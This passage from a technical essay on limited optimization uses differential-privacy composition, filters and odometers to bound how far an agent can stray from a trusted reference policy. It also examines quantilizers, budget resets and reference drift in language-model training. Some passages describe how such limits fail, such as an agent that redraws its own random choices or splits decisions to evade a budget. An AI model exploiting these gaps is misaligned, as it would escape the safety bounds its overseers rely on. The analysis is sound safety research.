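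$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an output is its privacy loss. The terms correspond to those for limited optimizers as follows:

| Privacy | Optimization |
|---|---|
| Dataset with one person's record | Optimized policy |
| Neighbouring dataset without it | Reference policy |
| Query | Decision |
| Published answer | Action |
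| Privacy loss | Log likelihood ratio |

Because x and x′ are interchangeable, the privacy limit applies in both directions, so an output's probability can neither rise nor fall by more than a factor of e^ε. A quantilizer's limit applies only to increases, since a quantilizer can reduce an action's probability to zero.

### Basic and advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, give two rules for combining the privacy losses of k queries. Under basic composition the losses add, so k queries with a limit of ε each have a total limit of kε, which is the same product bound on likelihood ratios as before. Adam Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, points out that kε is the smallest possible total for a guarantee of this form.

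Advanced composition allows a small failure probability δ′. In the terms of this comparison, for any event E,

$$P_\pi(E)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon'}P_\rho(E)+\delta',\qquad \varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

The second term of ε′ limits the average total log ratio. To see why it is small, add the KL divergences in the two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\sum_a\big(\pi(a)-\rho(a)\big)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

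If the log ratio always lies between −ε and ε, the difference between the two probabilities is at most e^ε−1 times the smaller one. Each term in the sum is this difference times the log ratio, so the sum is at most ε(e^ε−1), or about ε² for small ε. With ε = 0.01, the average log ratio per step is at most about 0.0001 nats, a hundredth of the maximum.

The first term covers fluctuations around that average. The log ratio is positive at some steps and negative at others, so the values partly cancel, and their typical sum grows with the square root of k. The steps don't have to be independent. Dwork and colleagues let an adversary choose each query, and even each pair of datasets, after seeing the earlier answers. The result therefore also covers an agent that reacts to its history, as long as the two-sided limit holds at every history.

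### Reweighting actions by their scores

One optimizer that qualifies multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score s(a), then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\rho(a)\,e^{\varepsilon s(a)}$$

For a single decision, this policy maximizes the expected score minus 1/ε times the KL divergence, which is the objective of an ordinary KL penalty. If ε = 0.01 and scores lie between 0 and 1, the log ratio for each decision stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Over 10,000 decisions, simple addition limits the total log ratio to 100 nats. Advanced composition lowers that limit to about 6.3 nats (5.26 + 1.01), with a failure probability of one in a million.

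This policy has the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy tool for choosing an option with a high score. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) uses the fact that the mechanism's log ratios for any one choice lie within an interval of width ε, while the general two-sided limit allows a width of 2ε. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, derive a tighter bound from this property. For small ε it is very nearly

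$$\varepsilon'\approx\frac{k\varepsilon^2}{8}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(1/\delta')}{2}}$$

which comes to 2.75 nats for the same 10,000 steps.

That is close to the truth in a simple case. Suppose half of the reference policy's choices score 1 and half score 0. The reweighted policy takes a high-scoring action 50.25% of the time, and each step's log ratio is about 0.005 or −0.005. Convolving the distributions of the steps gives the distribution of the total, a method that *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes for privacy losses. Over 10,000 steps, the total averages 0.125 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and exceeds about 2.5 nats once in a million runs. It would reach 50 nats if every action scored 1, but the chance of that is negligible.

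The saving doesn't last forever, because the average grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually outweighs the fluctuations. The table uses ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of one in a million.

| Steps | Simple addition | Advanced composition | Tighter bound for reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 nat | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 2.75 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 153 | 39 |
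| 100 million | 1 million | 10,576 | 1,513 |

*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states the square-root rule only for fewer than 1/ε² queries, which is 10,000 in this example. Once reweighting reaches 13.8 nats, the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster becomes useless. This takes about 190,000 steps under the tighter bound, compared with 1,382 under simple addition.

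Such a weak optimizer also gains little. In the example with two kinds of action, it raises the total score over 10,000 steps from 5,000 to 5,025. For the hospital agent's 1,000 orders and a budget of 10 nats, the tighter bound allows ε to be about 0.104 instead of 0.01. If each order were a choice between two equally likely options, the agent could pick the better one 52.6% of the time instead of 50.25%. The tighter bound's advantage disappears under stronger reweighting. A KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 10, where the formula of Dwork and colleagues is no better than simple addition.

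### Why quantilizers gain nothing

A quantilizer with q = 0.99 discards the worst 1% of the reference policy's actions and makes each remaining action 1.0101 times as likely, a log ratio of 0.01005. The reweighted policy's largest log ratio is about the same, but the quantilizer's log ratio has this value at every step. Nothing cancels, so the total after 10,000 steps is 100.5 nats in every run. A better analysis can't reduce this total, because the trajectories the quantilizer can produce have a combined probability of e^(−100.5) under the reference policy, and the quantilizer always produces one of them.

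The comparison should also allow for the quantilizer's higher score. If the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantilizer raises the average by 0.005 per step. Reweighting needs ε = 0.06 for the same gain, and its total is then at most about 20 nats, still a fifth of the quantilizer's.

An exception occurs when one action carries much of the reference probability. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, so a 0.99-quantilizer whose reference distribution is a fair coin picks heads 50.5% of the time and tails 49.5%. Square-root growth applies here because the change is small in both directions. A 0.5-quantilizer never picks tails, so square-root growth doesn't apply to it.

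Best-of-n falls between the two. With many possible actions, best-of-2 can make the worst ones almost impossible, so its log ratio has no lower limit. The log ratio varies, averaging 0.193 nats per step against a maximum of 0.693. Over 1,000 steps, the total is about 193 nats, give or take 16, instead of 693. But the expected total still grows in proportion to the number of steps, and choosing between even two candidates is too strong a selection to keep the per-step average small.

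A KL cap doesn't qualify either, because it limits only the average log-probability ratio. A cap of 0.0000125 nats per step allows a total of 0.125 nats over 10,000 steps, the same as the reweighted policy's average. A policy limited only by that total could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1.5%. The tighter bound limits the reweighted policy to about 17 in a million.

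A designer can make a quantilizer qualify by using it rarely. Suppose an agent imitates the reference policy but has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of acting as a 0.1-quantilizer. Each action's probability then stays between 0.999 and 1.009 times its reference value. The log ratios lie within an interval slightly narrower than 0.01, so the limit of 2.75 nats applies to 10,000 steps. However, the agent quantilizes only about ten times in those steps.

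### A failure probability smaller than the disaster

In privacy work the failure probability δ′ can be tiny, and Dwork and colleagues describe it as cryptographically small. For a safety guarantee, δ′ must be smaller than the disaster probability the designer will tolerate. Suppose a disaster has a reference probability of one in a billion. With δ′ at one in a million, the 10,000-step bound is about one disaster in a million runs, nearly all of it from δ′. Reducing δ′ to one in a billion lowers the bound to about 29 in a billion, while the divergence term rises only from 2.75 to 3.34 nats.

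A small δ′ loosens the bound only slightly, but the runs where the bound fails are those with the highest log ratios, so a designer shouldn't treat these failures as random. For a reweighted policy, they are largely the runs with the highest predicted scores. If the world model's errors make harmful plans look good, the harm is likely to occur in these runs.

Rényi divergence avoids the additive term. *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (2023) restates the result that if a procedure's log ratios lie within an interval of width ε, its Rényi divergence of order α is at most αε²/8 for every α above 1. Privacy researchers call this kind of limit zero-concentrated differential privacy. For the reweighted policy, the total divergence over 10,000 steps is at most 0.125α. With the best choice of α, the earlier bound on events then limits the probability of the one-in-a-billion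 disaster to about 22 in a billion, and that of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 12 in a million.

### The observer and the optimizer

Privacy rules protect against an outside observer, who can choose the questions but can't control the random draws the hospital uses to add noise. A limited optimizer makes the draws itself and also decides what to do next. The theorem allows each decision to depend on earlier ones, but it assumes the agent doesn't tamper with the draws. Suppose an agent has a 50.25% chance of taking the high-scoring action. If it can cancel a low-scoring choice and draw again once, that chance rises to about 75%, and the calculated budget no longer describes what the agent does. So the random draws have to happen somewhere the agent can't influence or repeat them.

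The formulas also assume that someone fixes the number of steps and each step's limit in advance. An agent that sets its next limit after seeing earlier results needs a running check, such as a filter or an odometer. Dong and colleagues found that, even with fixed limits, the best possible bound for exponential mechanisms is worse when the analyst chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. If the analyst chooses all the queries in advance, their bound allows about four times as many queries as the best general bound for the same total loss. The 2.75-nat figure already accounts for choices that depend on earlier results.

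A privacy researcher can calculate the output probabilities for both datasets, but an optimizer's designer usually has only a learned imitation of the trusted policy.

### Near access-freeness

A proposal for copyright protection illustrates the problem with limiting divergence one output at a time. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a safe version trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output diverges from the safe version's by at most k bits. If this is measured as maximum divergence, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe version to produce any given output. The safe version is the reference policy here.

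The limit can be large and still protect a single output, because reproducing a long work by accident is extremely unlikely. In an experiment with small images, Vyas and colleagues obtained a limit of about 501 bits. They estimate that a typical image carries about 7,680 bits, so an exact copy would have a probability below 2^(−7,000). But the limits add up over several outputs. After 16 prompts they total about 8,000 bits, more than the image contains, so they would no longer rule out a user recovering it piece by piece.

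Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this can happen for any k above zero. In his construction, the safe model answers every prompt with random bits. For k = 10, when a prompt names a position in the training data, the other model answers with the ten bits stored there. A hundred prompts recover a 1,000-bit text, even though each answer stays within its 10-bit limit.

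If k is less than one bit, the model gives one bit that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With a limit of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits), it is right 50.5% of the time. A user who repeats the question about 180,000 times and takes the majority answer gets that bit wrong about once in 100,000 attempts. About 180 million questions therefore recover the whole 1,000-bit text with 99% probability. The model meets the two-sided condition for square-root growth, but this only delays the reconstruction, because the bias always favors the right answer and the noise averages out.

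The criticism is therefore correct, although Aloni Cohen's claim that the guarantee doesn't compose is slightly too strong. A fixed limit per prompt does add up across prompts, like any maximum divergence, but near access-freeness puts no cap on the sum. Cohen's examples are deliberately contrived, and he accepts that the method may still give useful protection in practice.

He also shows that a single prompt can defeat the main algorithm of Vyas and colleagues. That algorithm splits the training data in two, so that each protected work is missing from one half, and trains a model on each half. It gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first model always answers a certain prompt with a memorized story, and the second gives that story a tiny probability, rescaling raises the story's probability to 1, because every other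 output has zero probability under the first model. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the algorithm's limit varies by prompt and is very large for this one.

The evidence from actual image models is less clear. Aloni Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that samples repeatedly and keeps the image closest to a protected one. Repetition raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64% with the original captions, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially written prompts. He considers this good evidence of a weakness, but notes that the researchers tested a modified version of the algorithm and that their attacker already knew the target image.

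Differentially private training avoids the build-up over prompts because it limits each training item's influence on the whole model. Nothing a user later does with the model, including asking millions of questions, can increase that influence. Aloni Cohen uses this to prove a copyright guarantee for users who would be very unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. The guarantee also requires that no protected work be the source of more than one training item. The bound weakens as the number of protected works grows, and Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical. Quantilizing complete plans instead of single steps has a similar advantage.

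## Running budgets that stop the optimizer

Advanced composition doesn't cover an agent that uses earlier results to decide how hard to optimize next. The hospital agent might use q = 0.5 for routine orders, switch to q = 0.01 when prices jump, and stop optimizing once it has saved enough. A designer can still limit the total divergence by tracking it as it accumulates and ending the optimization before it exceeds a budget.

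### Choosing the next limit after seeing results

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who keeps querying a database until a noisy answer passes a threshold. Nobody can know beforehand how many queries this will take. The advanced composition formula is not valid if it is applied after the analyst stops, to the queries actually asked.

An analyst who chooses when to stop can stop at a bad moment. Suppose each step adds a normally distributed amount to the total log ratio. After exactly 100 steps, the total is more than 1.96 standard deviations from its average in 5% of runs. But in about 37% of runs, it is that far out after at least one of the first 100 steps, and the analyst can stop there. If the run has no fixed length, the total is certain to pass this bound eventually.

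Simple addition does not have this weakness, because it bounds the log ratio on every possible history, not only most. Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the limits actually used gives a valid total even when each limit depends on earlier results. If the hospital agent places three orders, with q = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, their combined likelihood ratio is at most 2 × 10 × 100 = 2,000, or 7.6 nats, however the agent chose those values.

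### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this setting. A filter starts with a fixed budget and checks before each query whether the analyst may continue. It is valid if, however the analyst behaves, the privacy loss has at most a small probability δ of exceeding the budget while the filter still allows queries. An odometer has no preset budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss so far. With probability at least 1−δ, this bound must hold at every step.

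Their filter recovers square-root growth with somewhat worse constants. For 10,000 steps with a two-sided limit of 0.01 nats each and a failure probability of one in a million, it needs a budget of about 8.6 nats. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of this cost. Their filter stops the analyst before the next query would make

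$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_m \varepsilon_m^2}\;+\;\frac12\sum_m \varepsilon_m^2\;>\;\varepsilon$$

where ε_m is the limit for query m and ε is the budget. The 10,000 steps now need 5.8 nats, as they would under the sharpest form of advanced composition with every limit fixed in advance. (The 6.3 nats given earlier came from an older formula with a larger second term.) Only the sum of the squares matters, so the analyst could equally well run 100 steps at 0.1, or any mixture with the same sum, and decide along the way.

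Rogers and colleagues prove that any valid odometer must sometimes give a larger bound than a filter, because the analyst may stop at whichever step makes the bound look worst. Leaving constants aside, ln(1/δ) in the square root becomes ln(ln(n)/δ), where n is the size of the dataset and, in their proof, also the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this raises the square-root term by about 37% if δ is 0.05, but only about 9% if δ is one in a million. The odometers of Whitehouse and colleagues can match advanced composition at one step chosen beforehand, or come within a similar small factor of it at every step.

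An ordinary quantilizer still gains nothing from square-root growth, so its designer has to use simple addition.

### When a filter costs nothing extra

Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, call a filter free if letting the analyst choose the limits along the way doesn't weaken the guarantee. Filters that add up maximum divergences or Rényi divergences are free. The same holds for KL divergence. By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is the average over histories of the summed step divergences, so it stays within a budget if the sum does on every history.

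A filter could instead track the whole distribution of each step's log ratio and convolve these distributions, which gives exact totals when the steps are fixed in advance. Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, such a filter is free for every budget only if any two combinations of allowed queries are comparable, meaning that one reveals at least as much as the other in every respect. Ordinary privacy queries don't meet this condition.

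A two-step example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the budget lets an event's probability rise to at most twice its reference probability plus 6.25 percentage points. The agent first flips a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, where the reference policy flips a fair one. Next it can either flip the biased coin again or try a rare action, which it takes with probability 8% and the reference policy takes with probability 1%. An agent that settles on either option beforehand stays within the budget. Now suppose it flips again after heads but tries the rare action after tails. The event "two heads, or tails and then the rare action" has a probability of 25.5% under the reference policy and 58.25% under the agent's, which exceeds the 57.25% the budget allows. Each branch looked acceptable because it was evaluated as if the agent would have chosen the same option on the other branch.

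The damage is limited for queries whose log ratios have the same distribution in both directions. Regehr and colleagues show that, for these queries, k rounds under an exact filter inflate the intended guarantee by a factor that grows at most in proportion to log k. They also give a safe way to build a filter, which is to set the remaining budget after each step so that, combined with what the step used, it never exceeds the previous budget. On average, one filter built this way allows about 1.57 times as many small queries as an older filter based on the normal distribution, and asymptotically as many as a schedule fixed in advance.

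### What the account may include

An account can rest on the original plan alone, on the policies the agent actually used, or on the actions it actually took. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, prove that each extra level of information can improve a filter without limit. (Sophie Taylor, the first author, is not the Jessica Taylor who proposed the quantilizer.)

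In each round of their first construction, the process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to a mechanism that reveals the entire database. A filter that is told which mechanism comes next can allow at least 631 releases on average, while a filter given only the original plan can average no more than 1.001. In the second construction, privacy loss is rare, but only the output shows whether it has happened. A filter that uses the outputs can allow at least 415 releases on average, while one that uses only the mechanisms can allow at most 1.54. (These averages exclude the longest one-billionth of runs, because a guarantee with that failure probability can't control them.) Taylor and colleagues designed these cases to make the differences large and don't claim that they are typical.

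Giving an odometer access to the outputs can reduce the expected peak overestimate from an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps to at most 2 nats.

Taylor and colleagues prove that no deterministic filter based only on the loss so far and the description of future steps can be both valid for every process and minimally useful, meaning that it allows one release whenever some valid filter could allow arbitrarily many. The difficulty comes from allowing some probability of failure. A risky step may be acceptable once but not repeatedly, and such a filter treats the first and tenth attempts the same if the recorded loss hasn't changed. A designer can avoid this problem by allowing no probability of failure and refusing every step that could break the budget, but this sometimes means refusing steps that would have been acceptable.

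### The fallback rule

For an optimizer, this leads to a simple procedure:

1. Choose a budget b in nats and set the running total S to zero.
2. Before each choice, compare the optimized policy's probability for every available action with the reference policy's, and find the largest log ratio, m.
3. If S + m is at most b, draw the action from the optimized policy. Otherwise, draw it from the reference policy.
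4. Add the log ratio of the policy that made the draw, for the action drawn, to S. This is zero for the reference policy. Then return to step 2.

Write π′ for the resulting policy. S starts at zero and can never exceed b, because the agent optimizes only when every possible action would keep S within the budget, and falling back adds nothing. At the end of a trajectory, S is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, since the environment's responses cancel as before. For any event E, summing over the trajectories in which it occurs gives

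$$P_{\pi'}(E)=\sum_{\tau\in E}e^{S(\tau)}P_\rho(\tau)\;\le\;e^{b}\,P_\rho(E)$$

The bound does not depend on the number of steps. It also covers a disaster with no deadline, because the inequality holds for "disaster by step T" at every T and therefore in the limit. The same argument limits the expected value of any non-negative harm to e^b times its reference value, whether or not the harm is additive. This extends Jessica Taylor's guarantee for a single choice to a lifetime of choices.

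With b = 7, the factor is about 1,100. The hospital agent with q = 0.1 uses 2.30 nats per order, so it can optimize three orders. It can use the remaining 0.09 nats on a fourth order with q = 0.912, but must then order like the pharmacist for the rest of the year. In the 20-flip example, the same budget lets a 0.5-quantilizer force ten heads before it has to flip fairly, which lowers the probability of a harm that needs 20 heads from 1 to about 1 in 1,000.

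Policies that sometimes take a less favoured action last longer, because an action that is less likely than under the reference policy has a negative log ratio and lowers S. Best-of-2 sampling among many options can add up to 0.69 nats per choice, so adding up its limits would allow ten choices under a 7-nat budget. Its actual log ratio averages only 0.193, and the fallback rule allows about 34 on average. The difference is far greater for a very weak optimizer that takes the better of two equally likely options 50.25% of the time:

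| Budget b | Largest factor | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster | Orders with q = 0.1 | Average steps with a 50.25% lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 148 | 1 in 6,738 | 2 | 400,000 |
| 7 nats | 1,097 | 1 in 912 | 3 | 560,000 |
| 10 nats | 22,026 | 1 in 45 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 14 nats | 1.2 million | no limit | 6 | 1.12 million |

Over 560,000 steps, the weak optimizer makes about 1,400 more good choices than the reference policy would. Adding up the limits would have stopped it after about 1,400 steps, with a gain of three or four good choices. Here the fallback rule benefits from cancellation without any failure probability.

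The budget check has to come before the agent draws an action. Suppose the agent draws first, and the designer discards any action that would break the budget and draws again from the reference policy. Let the reference probabilities of three actions be 50%, 40% and 10%, the optimized ones 60%, 0% and 40%, and the remaining budget a factor of 1.2. The first action passes, since the ratio of its optimized to its reference probability is exactly 1.2, and the third fails. But 40% of the time the agent draws again, and half of those draws give the first action. Its probability is therefore 80%, a ratio of 1.6, which is over the budget. A safe way to weaken the optimization is to mix the two policies, giving the optimized one a weight small enough that no action's ratio exceeds the remaining budget.

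### Published relatives

The closest published methods limit each step or round separately. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) train a robot-control policy whose likelihood ratio to a safe base policy is capped at α at every step. By the usual product bound, the trained policy's chance of violating a safety rule over T steps is at most α^T times the base policy's. They acknowledge that this bound becomes useless for long episodes. Keeping the total factor to 1,100 over 1,000 steps would need α = 1.007 at every step. A running budget instead lets the agent diverge more on the choices where it helps most.

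The fallback rule leaves the designer to decide how large the ratio can safely be. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for setting that limit. It reweights records of a safe policy's actions and losses by the likelihood ratio, then uses them to find how far a new policy can diverge from the safe one while keeping its expected loss within the user's tolerance. This guarantee holds with a finite number of records. In tests on designing biological sequences, moderate limits improved the results because the optimizer wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

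*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also works round by round. The learner adjusts a setting, such as the randomness of its choices, to keep the next round's expected loss within a tolerance. The method assumes a fallback policy that already meets that tolerance. A per-round limit suits frequent, tolerable losses. With a 1% chance of a violation per round, 1,000 rounds would produce ten violations on average, which may be acceptable if each is a failed laboratory design but not if each is an explosion.

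The silent teachers that Cohen and colleagues trained carried their remaining budget from one token to the next, but it was a KL budget, which protects less well against rare disasters.

### After the budget runs out

Once an agent has spent its whole budget, it must imitate the reference policy permanently. At S = b, it may not make any action more likely than it is under that policy, and drawing from the policy leaves S unchanged. For the hospital, three optimized orders a year would hardly justify the system. Spreading the 7 nats evenly over 1,000 orders would again leave almost no optimization in each.

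In privacy work, a filter can stop answering queries. An agent that stopped ordering medicines would be doing something a pharmacist never does, and the bound would not cover the harm from empty shelves. The agent therefore has to fall back to the reference policy instead of shutting down, unless the reference policy itself sometimes shuts down in that situation.

The agent's three orders could also leave the stockroom in a state that the imitator has rarely seen, and the imitator, as the fallback, must then manage from there. The bound still holds relative to the imitator's own chance of reaching that state and failing in it, but people may never have faced that state.

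### Refilling the budget

An operator whose agent has become an imitator will be tempted to reset S to zero. Each reset multiplies the permitted factor by e^b. After one reset, the 0.5-quantilizer can force its other ten heads, and the harm that needs 20 heads becomes certain. A hospital that granted 7 nats every month would allow 84 nats in a year, a factor of about 3 × 10^36. Restarting the agent with a fresh account has the same effect, even if nobody thinks of it as a reset.

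A monthly budget still gives a guarantee for each month, relative to a pharmacist who takes over the stockroom on the first day in whatever state the agent has left it. If this pharmacist's chance of a disaster within the month were at most one in a billion in every such state, the agent's chance over the year would be at most about 13 in a million. But per-step limits needed the same demanding premise, that the pharmacist would be this safe after every possible history, and a harm that the agent assembles over several months violates it.

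Steps with negative log ratios can legitimately restore budget, because they are part of the trajectory's true likelihood ratio. The agent can't gain budget this way on average, since the expected log ratio of any step is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A quantilizer with many small options, or any agent that always takes its top choice, never regains any budget.

### Knowing the reference policy and its risks

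Tracking the budget generally requires the reference policy's action probabilities at every history the agent reaches. A language model provides these for each token. For an exact quantilizer, q is enough, because the largest ratio is 1/q by design. For a robot or a planner that searches over complex actions, it may be difficult to find the largest ratio before each draw.

As the red-light example showed, even a correct account measures the agent's distance from the imitator, not from the people the imitator learned from. If the imitator is twice as likely as a pharmacist to take each of ten harmful actions, the agent's true factor can be 1,024 times the recorded one.

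The harm must also be very rare under the reference policy. To keep the probability of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 with b = 7, the reference probability must be below about 1 in 11 million over the agent's whole working life. Cloete and colleagues estimate such probabilities by running the base policy and counting violations. If N runs are all safe, the probability is at most ε with confidence 1−(1−ε)^N, so reaching 1 in 11 million with 99% confidence would take about 50 million safe runs. If each run is a year of a hospital's operation, nobody can collect that evidence, and the designer has to justify the figure another way.

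## Splitting actions, resetting the reference and delegating

The effect of a per-decision limit on the hospital agent depends on what counts as a decision. An order for medicine is one decision if the agent ranks complete orders, but four if it ranks the drug, the quantity, the supplier and the delivery date separately. With q = 0.1, an agent that ranks complete orders is at most 10 times as likely as the pharmacist to place a given order, while one that ranks the four parts separately can be up to 10,000 times as likely.

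### One order or four decisions

Splitting one act into m parts, each with its own limit of 1/q, raises the cap on the whole act to (1/q)^m. With q = 0.1, if the agent filled in the order form one character at a time and each of 30 characters counted as a decision, the cap would be 10^30. A designer can compensate by limiting each part more strictly. For four parts, raising q from 0.1 to 0.56 lowers the factor allowed for each part from 10 to about 1.8, which keeps the cap on the whole order at about 10. But this works only if the designer knows the number of parts in advance and the agent can't change it.

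A trajectory budget doesn't have this problem. Write an order x as its parts x₁, …, x_m. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{\rho(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

The left side doesn't depend on how anyone divides the order. A 7-nat budget therefore allows a factor of about 1,097 whether the designer measures optimization per order, per part or per character. If the agent uses q = 0.1 for each part, it can optimize the drug, the quantity and the supplier of its first order. It must then choose the delivery date, and everything else for the rest of the year, almost exactly as the pharmacist would.

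Limits on an average have the opposite problem, because splitting lowers it. Suppose a 1,000-token response diverges from the older policy by 80 nats in total, or 0.08 per token. The 0.05-nat threshold that Hu and colleagues recommend would reject it. If a different tokenizer cut the same text into 2,000 tokens with the same total divergence, the average would be 0.04 and the response would pass.

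They use an average for a practical reason. The product of all the token ratios grows or shrinks with length, and the largest divergence at any single token tends to be higher in longer responses, so fixed thresholds on either are stricter for long responses. Length-normalized limits can also fail. In earlier runs, bounds of 0.999 and 1.001 on the geometric mean of the token ratios rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

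### Decisions by time, by token and by effect

Decisions can be defined by the clock, since an agent can't create extra days, but the choice of interval is arbitrary and changes the total. Suppose the hospital treats each day's orders together as one decision with q = 0.1. The agent then gets 365 allowances a year, or 840 nats, instead of the 2,303 nats it gets for 1,000 separate orders. With one allowance per hour, it would get about 20,000 nats a year. A rate avoids this problem, because 0.02 nats per day comes to 7.3 nats per year even if the designer applies a twenty-fourth of it every hour. Such a rate is a trajectory budget that grows with time.

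Tokens are convenient units because a language model supplies a probability for each one, but they have little to do with consequences. A word may be one token or four, depending on the tokenizer. *EPIC*, by Li and colleagues, shows that token-by-token clipping can miss a large cumulative change. If each token becomes 1.1 times as likely, every token may stay within its own limit, but a 20-token text becomes 6.7 times as likely. *EPIC* checks the cumulative ratio of new to old probability at every token. In training on data from an outdated version of the model, it scored 6.5 percentage points higher on mathematics problems than a method that clips whole responses. Its limit on cumulative change still grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a longer way of writing the same thing is allowed to change more.

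Defining decisions by their effects would be more meaningful. If two sequences of clicks place the same order, they can count as the same action, and merging them never increases the divergence. But it is difficult to decide which actions have the same effect. The hospital agent's world model overstates how long refrigerated drugs keep, so it may predict the same result from a four-week supply and an eight-week supply. If the designer merged these orders on that basis, the agent could switch entirely from the smaller order to the larger one without any recorded divergence, and the extra stock would spoil.

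The additive guarantee requires each decision to be large enough that harms don't depend on combinations of decisions. If ten large orders within a week overload the refrigerator, a decision must cover at least a week of orders, and weeks must not affect one another. Few real tasks probably divide this neatly. When the right size is unclear, larger decisions are safer, because treating several choices as one decision can only tighten the limit, though it also leaves less room to optimize.

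### A reference that moves

Retraining raises a similar problem. Developers often limit how far each new version of a model can move from the last one, so every update gets a new allowance and a new reference policy.

Suppose a policy chooses the size of an order from a bell curve with an average of 100 boxes and a standard deviation of 20. An update that moves the average by δ and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged has a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²). A limit of 0.01 nats therefore allows a move of 2.83 boxes. After n updates in the same direction, the average has moved by nδ, and the divergence from the original policy is

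$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{(n\delta)^2}{2\sigma^2}=n^2\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

After 100 updates, this is 100 nats, although the limits sum to 1 nat. The average order is then about 383 boxes. The last column of the table shows the chance of an order above 195 boxes, which was one in a million under the original policy.

| Updates | Sum of the limits | Divergence from the original | Chance of an order above 195 boxes |
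|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 34 | 0.34 | 11.6 | 52% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | almost certain |

The growth is quadratic because the moves all point the same way. A policy with many independent settings could instead move in an unrelated direction each time, in which case the squared distances would add and 100 updates would leave it about 1 nat from the original. If each update reversed the last, the divergence would return to zero. The sum of the limits is therefore a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

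Splitting an update also lowers its recorded total. Dividing a 1-nat update into ten equal steps gives 0.01 nats per step, or 0.1 nats in all. As the steps get smaller, the sum approaches zero, even though the policy moves just as far.

Maximum divergence doesn't allow this, because the likelihood ratios between successive versions multiply. If each of 100 updates has a maximum divergence of 0.01 nats, the total is at most 1 nat. A limit on maximum divergence is also much stricter. The bell-curve policy couldn't make even one of its moves under it, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves has no upper bound. Repeated quantilization does satisfy such a limit. If a developer repeatedly trains a model to reproduce the better-scoring half of its own outputs, ten rounds leave the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution. Each round adds 0.693 nats, for a total of 6.93 nats.

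### The missing triangle inequality

Unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence from A to C can exceed the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent's KL divergence from a trusted policy can be infinite even if both are arbitrarily close to the same base policy. The earlier example of a model that sometimes takes an action people never take is one such case.

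A chain of updates from π₀ to π₁ to π₂ is a different case, because developers measure each policy against the one before it. The relevant identity is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\Big]$$

The last average uses outcomes from π₂, which may strongly favour whatever the first update made more likely. If it used outcomes from π₁ instead, it would equal the divergence of the first update, and the two divergences would add.

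Suppose the original model writes a certain text with probability e^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^434. One update raises this to 1 in 100,000, and a second raises it to 1 in 500. Each update moves the policy less than 0.01 nats from the previous one, but the final policy is about 2 nats from the original. With an even less likely text, the final divergence could be as large as we like, so no fixed multiple of the per-update limits bounds the total.

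### Resets in language-model training

*EPIC* and similar methods measure each update against a recent version of the model. Many developers also penalize divergence from a separate reference model, and some change that reference during training.

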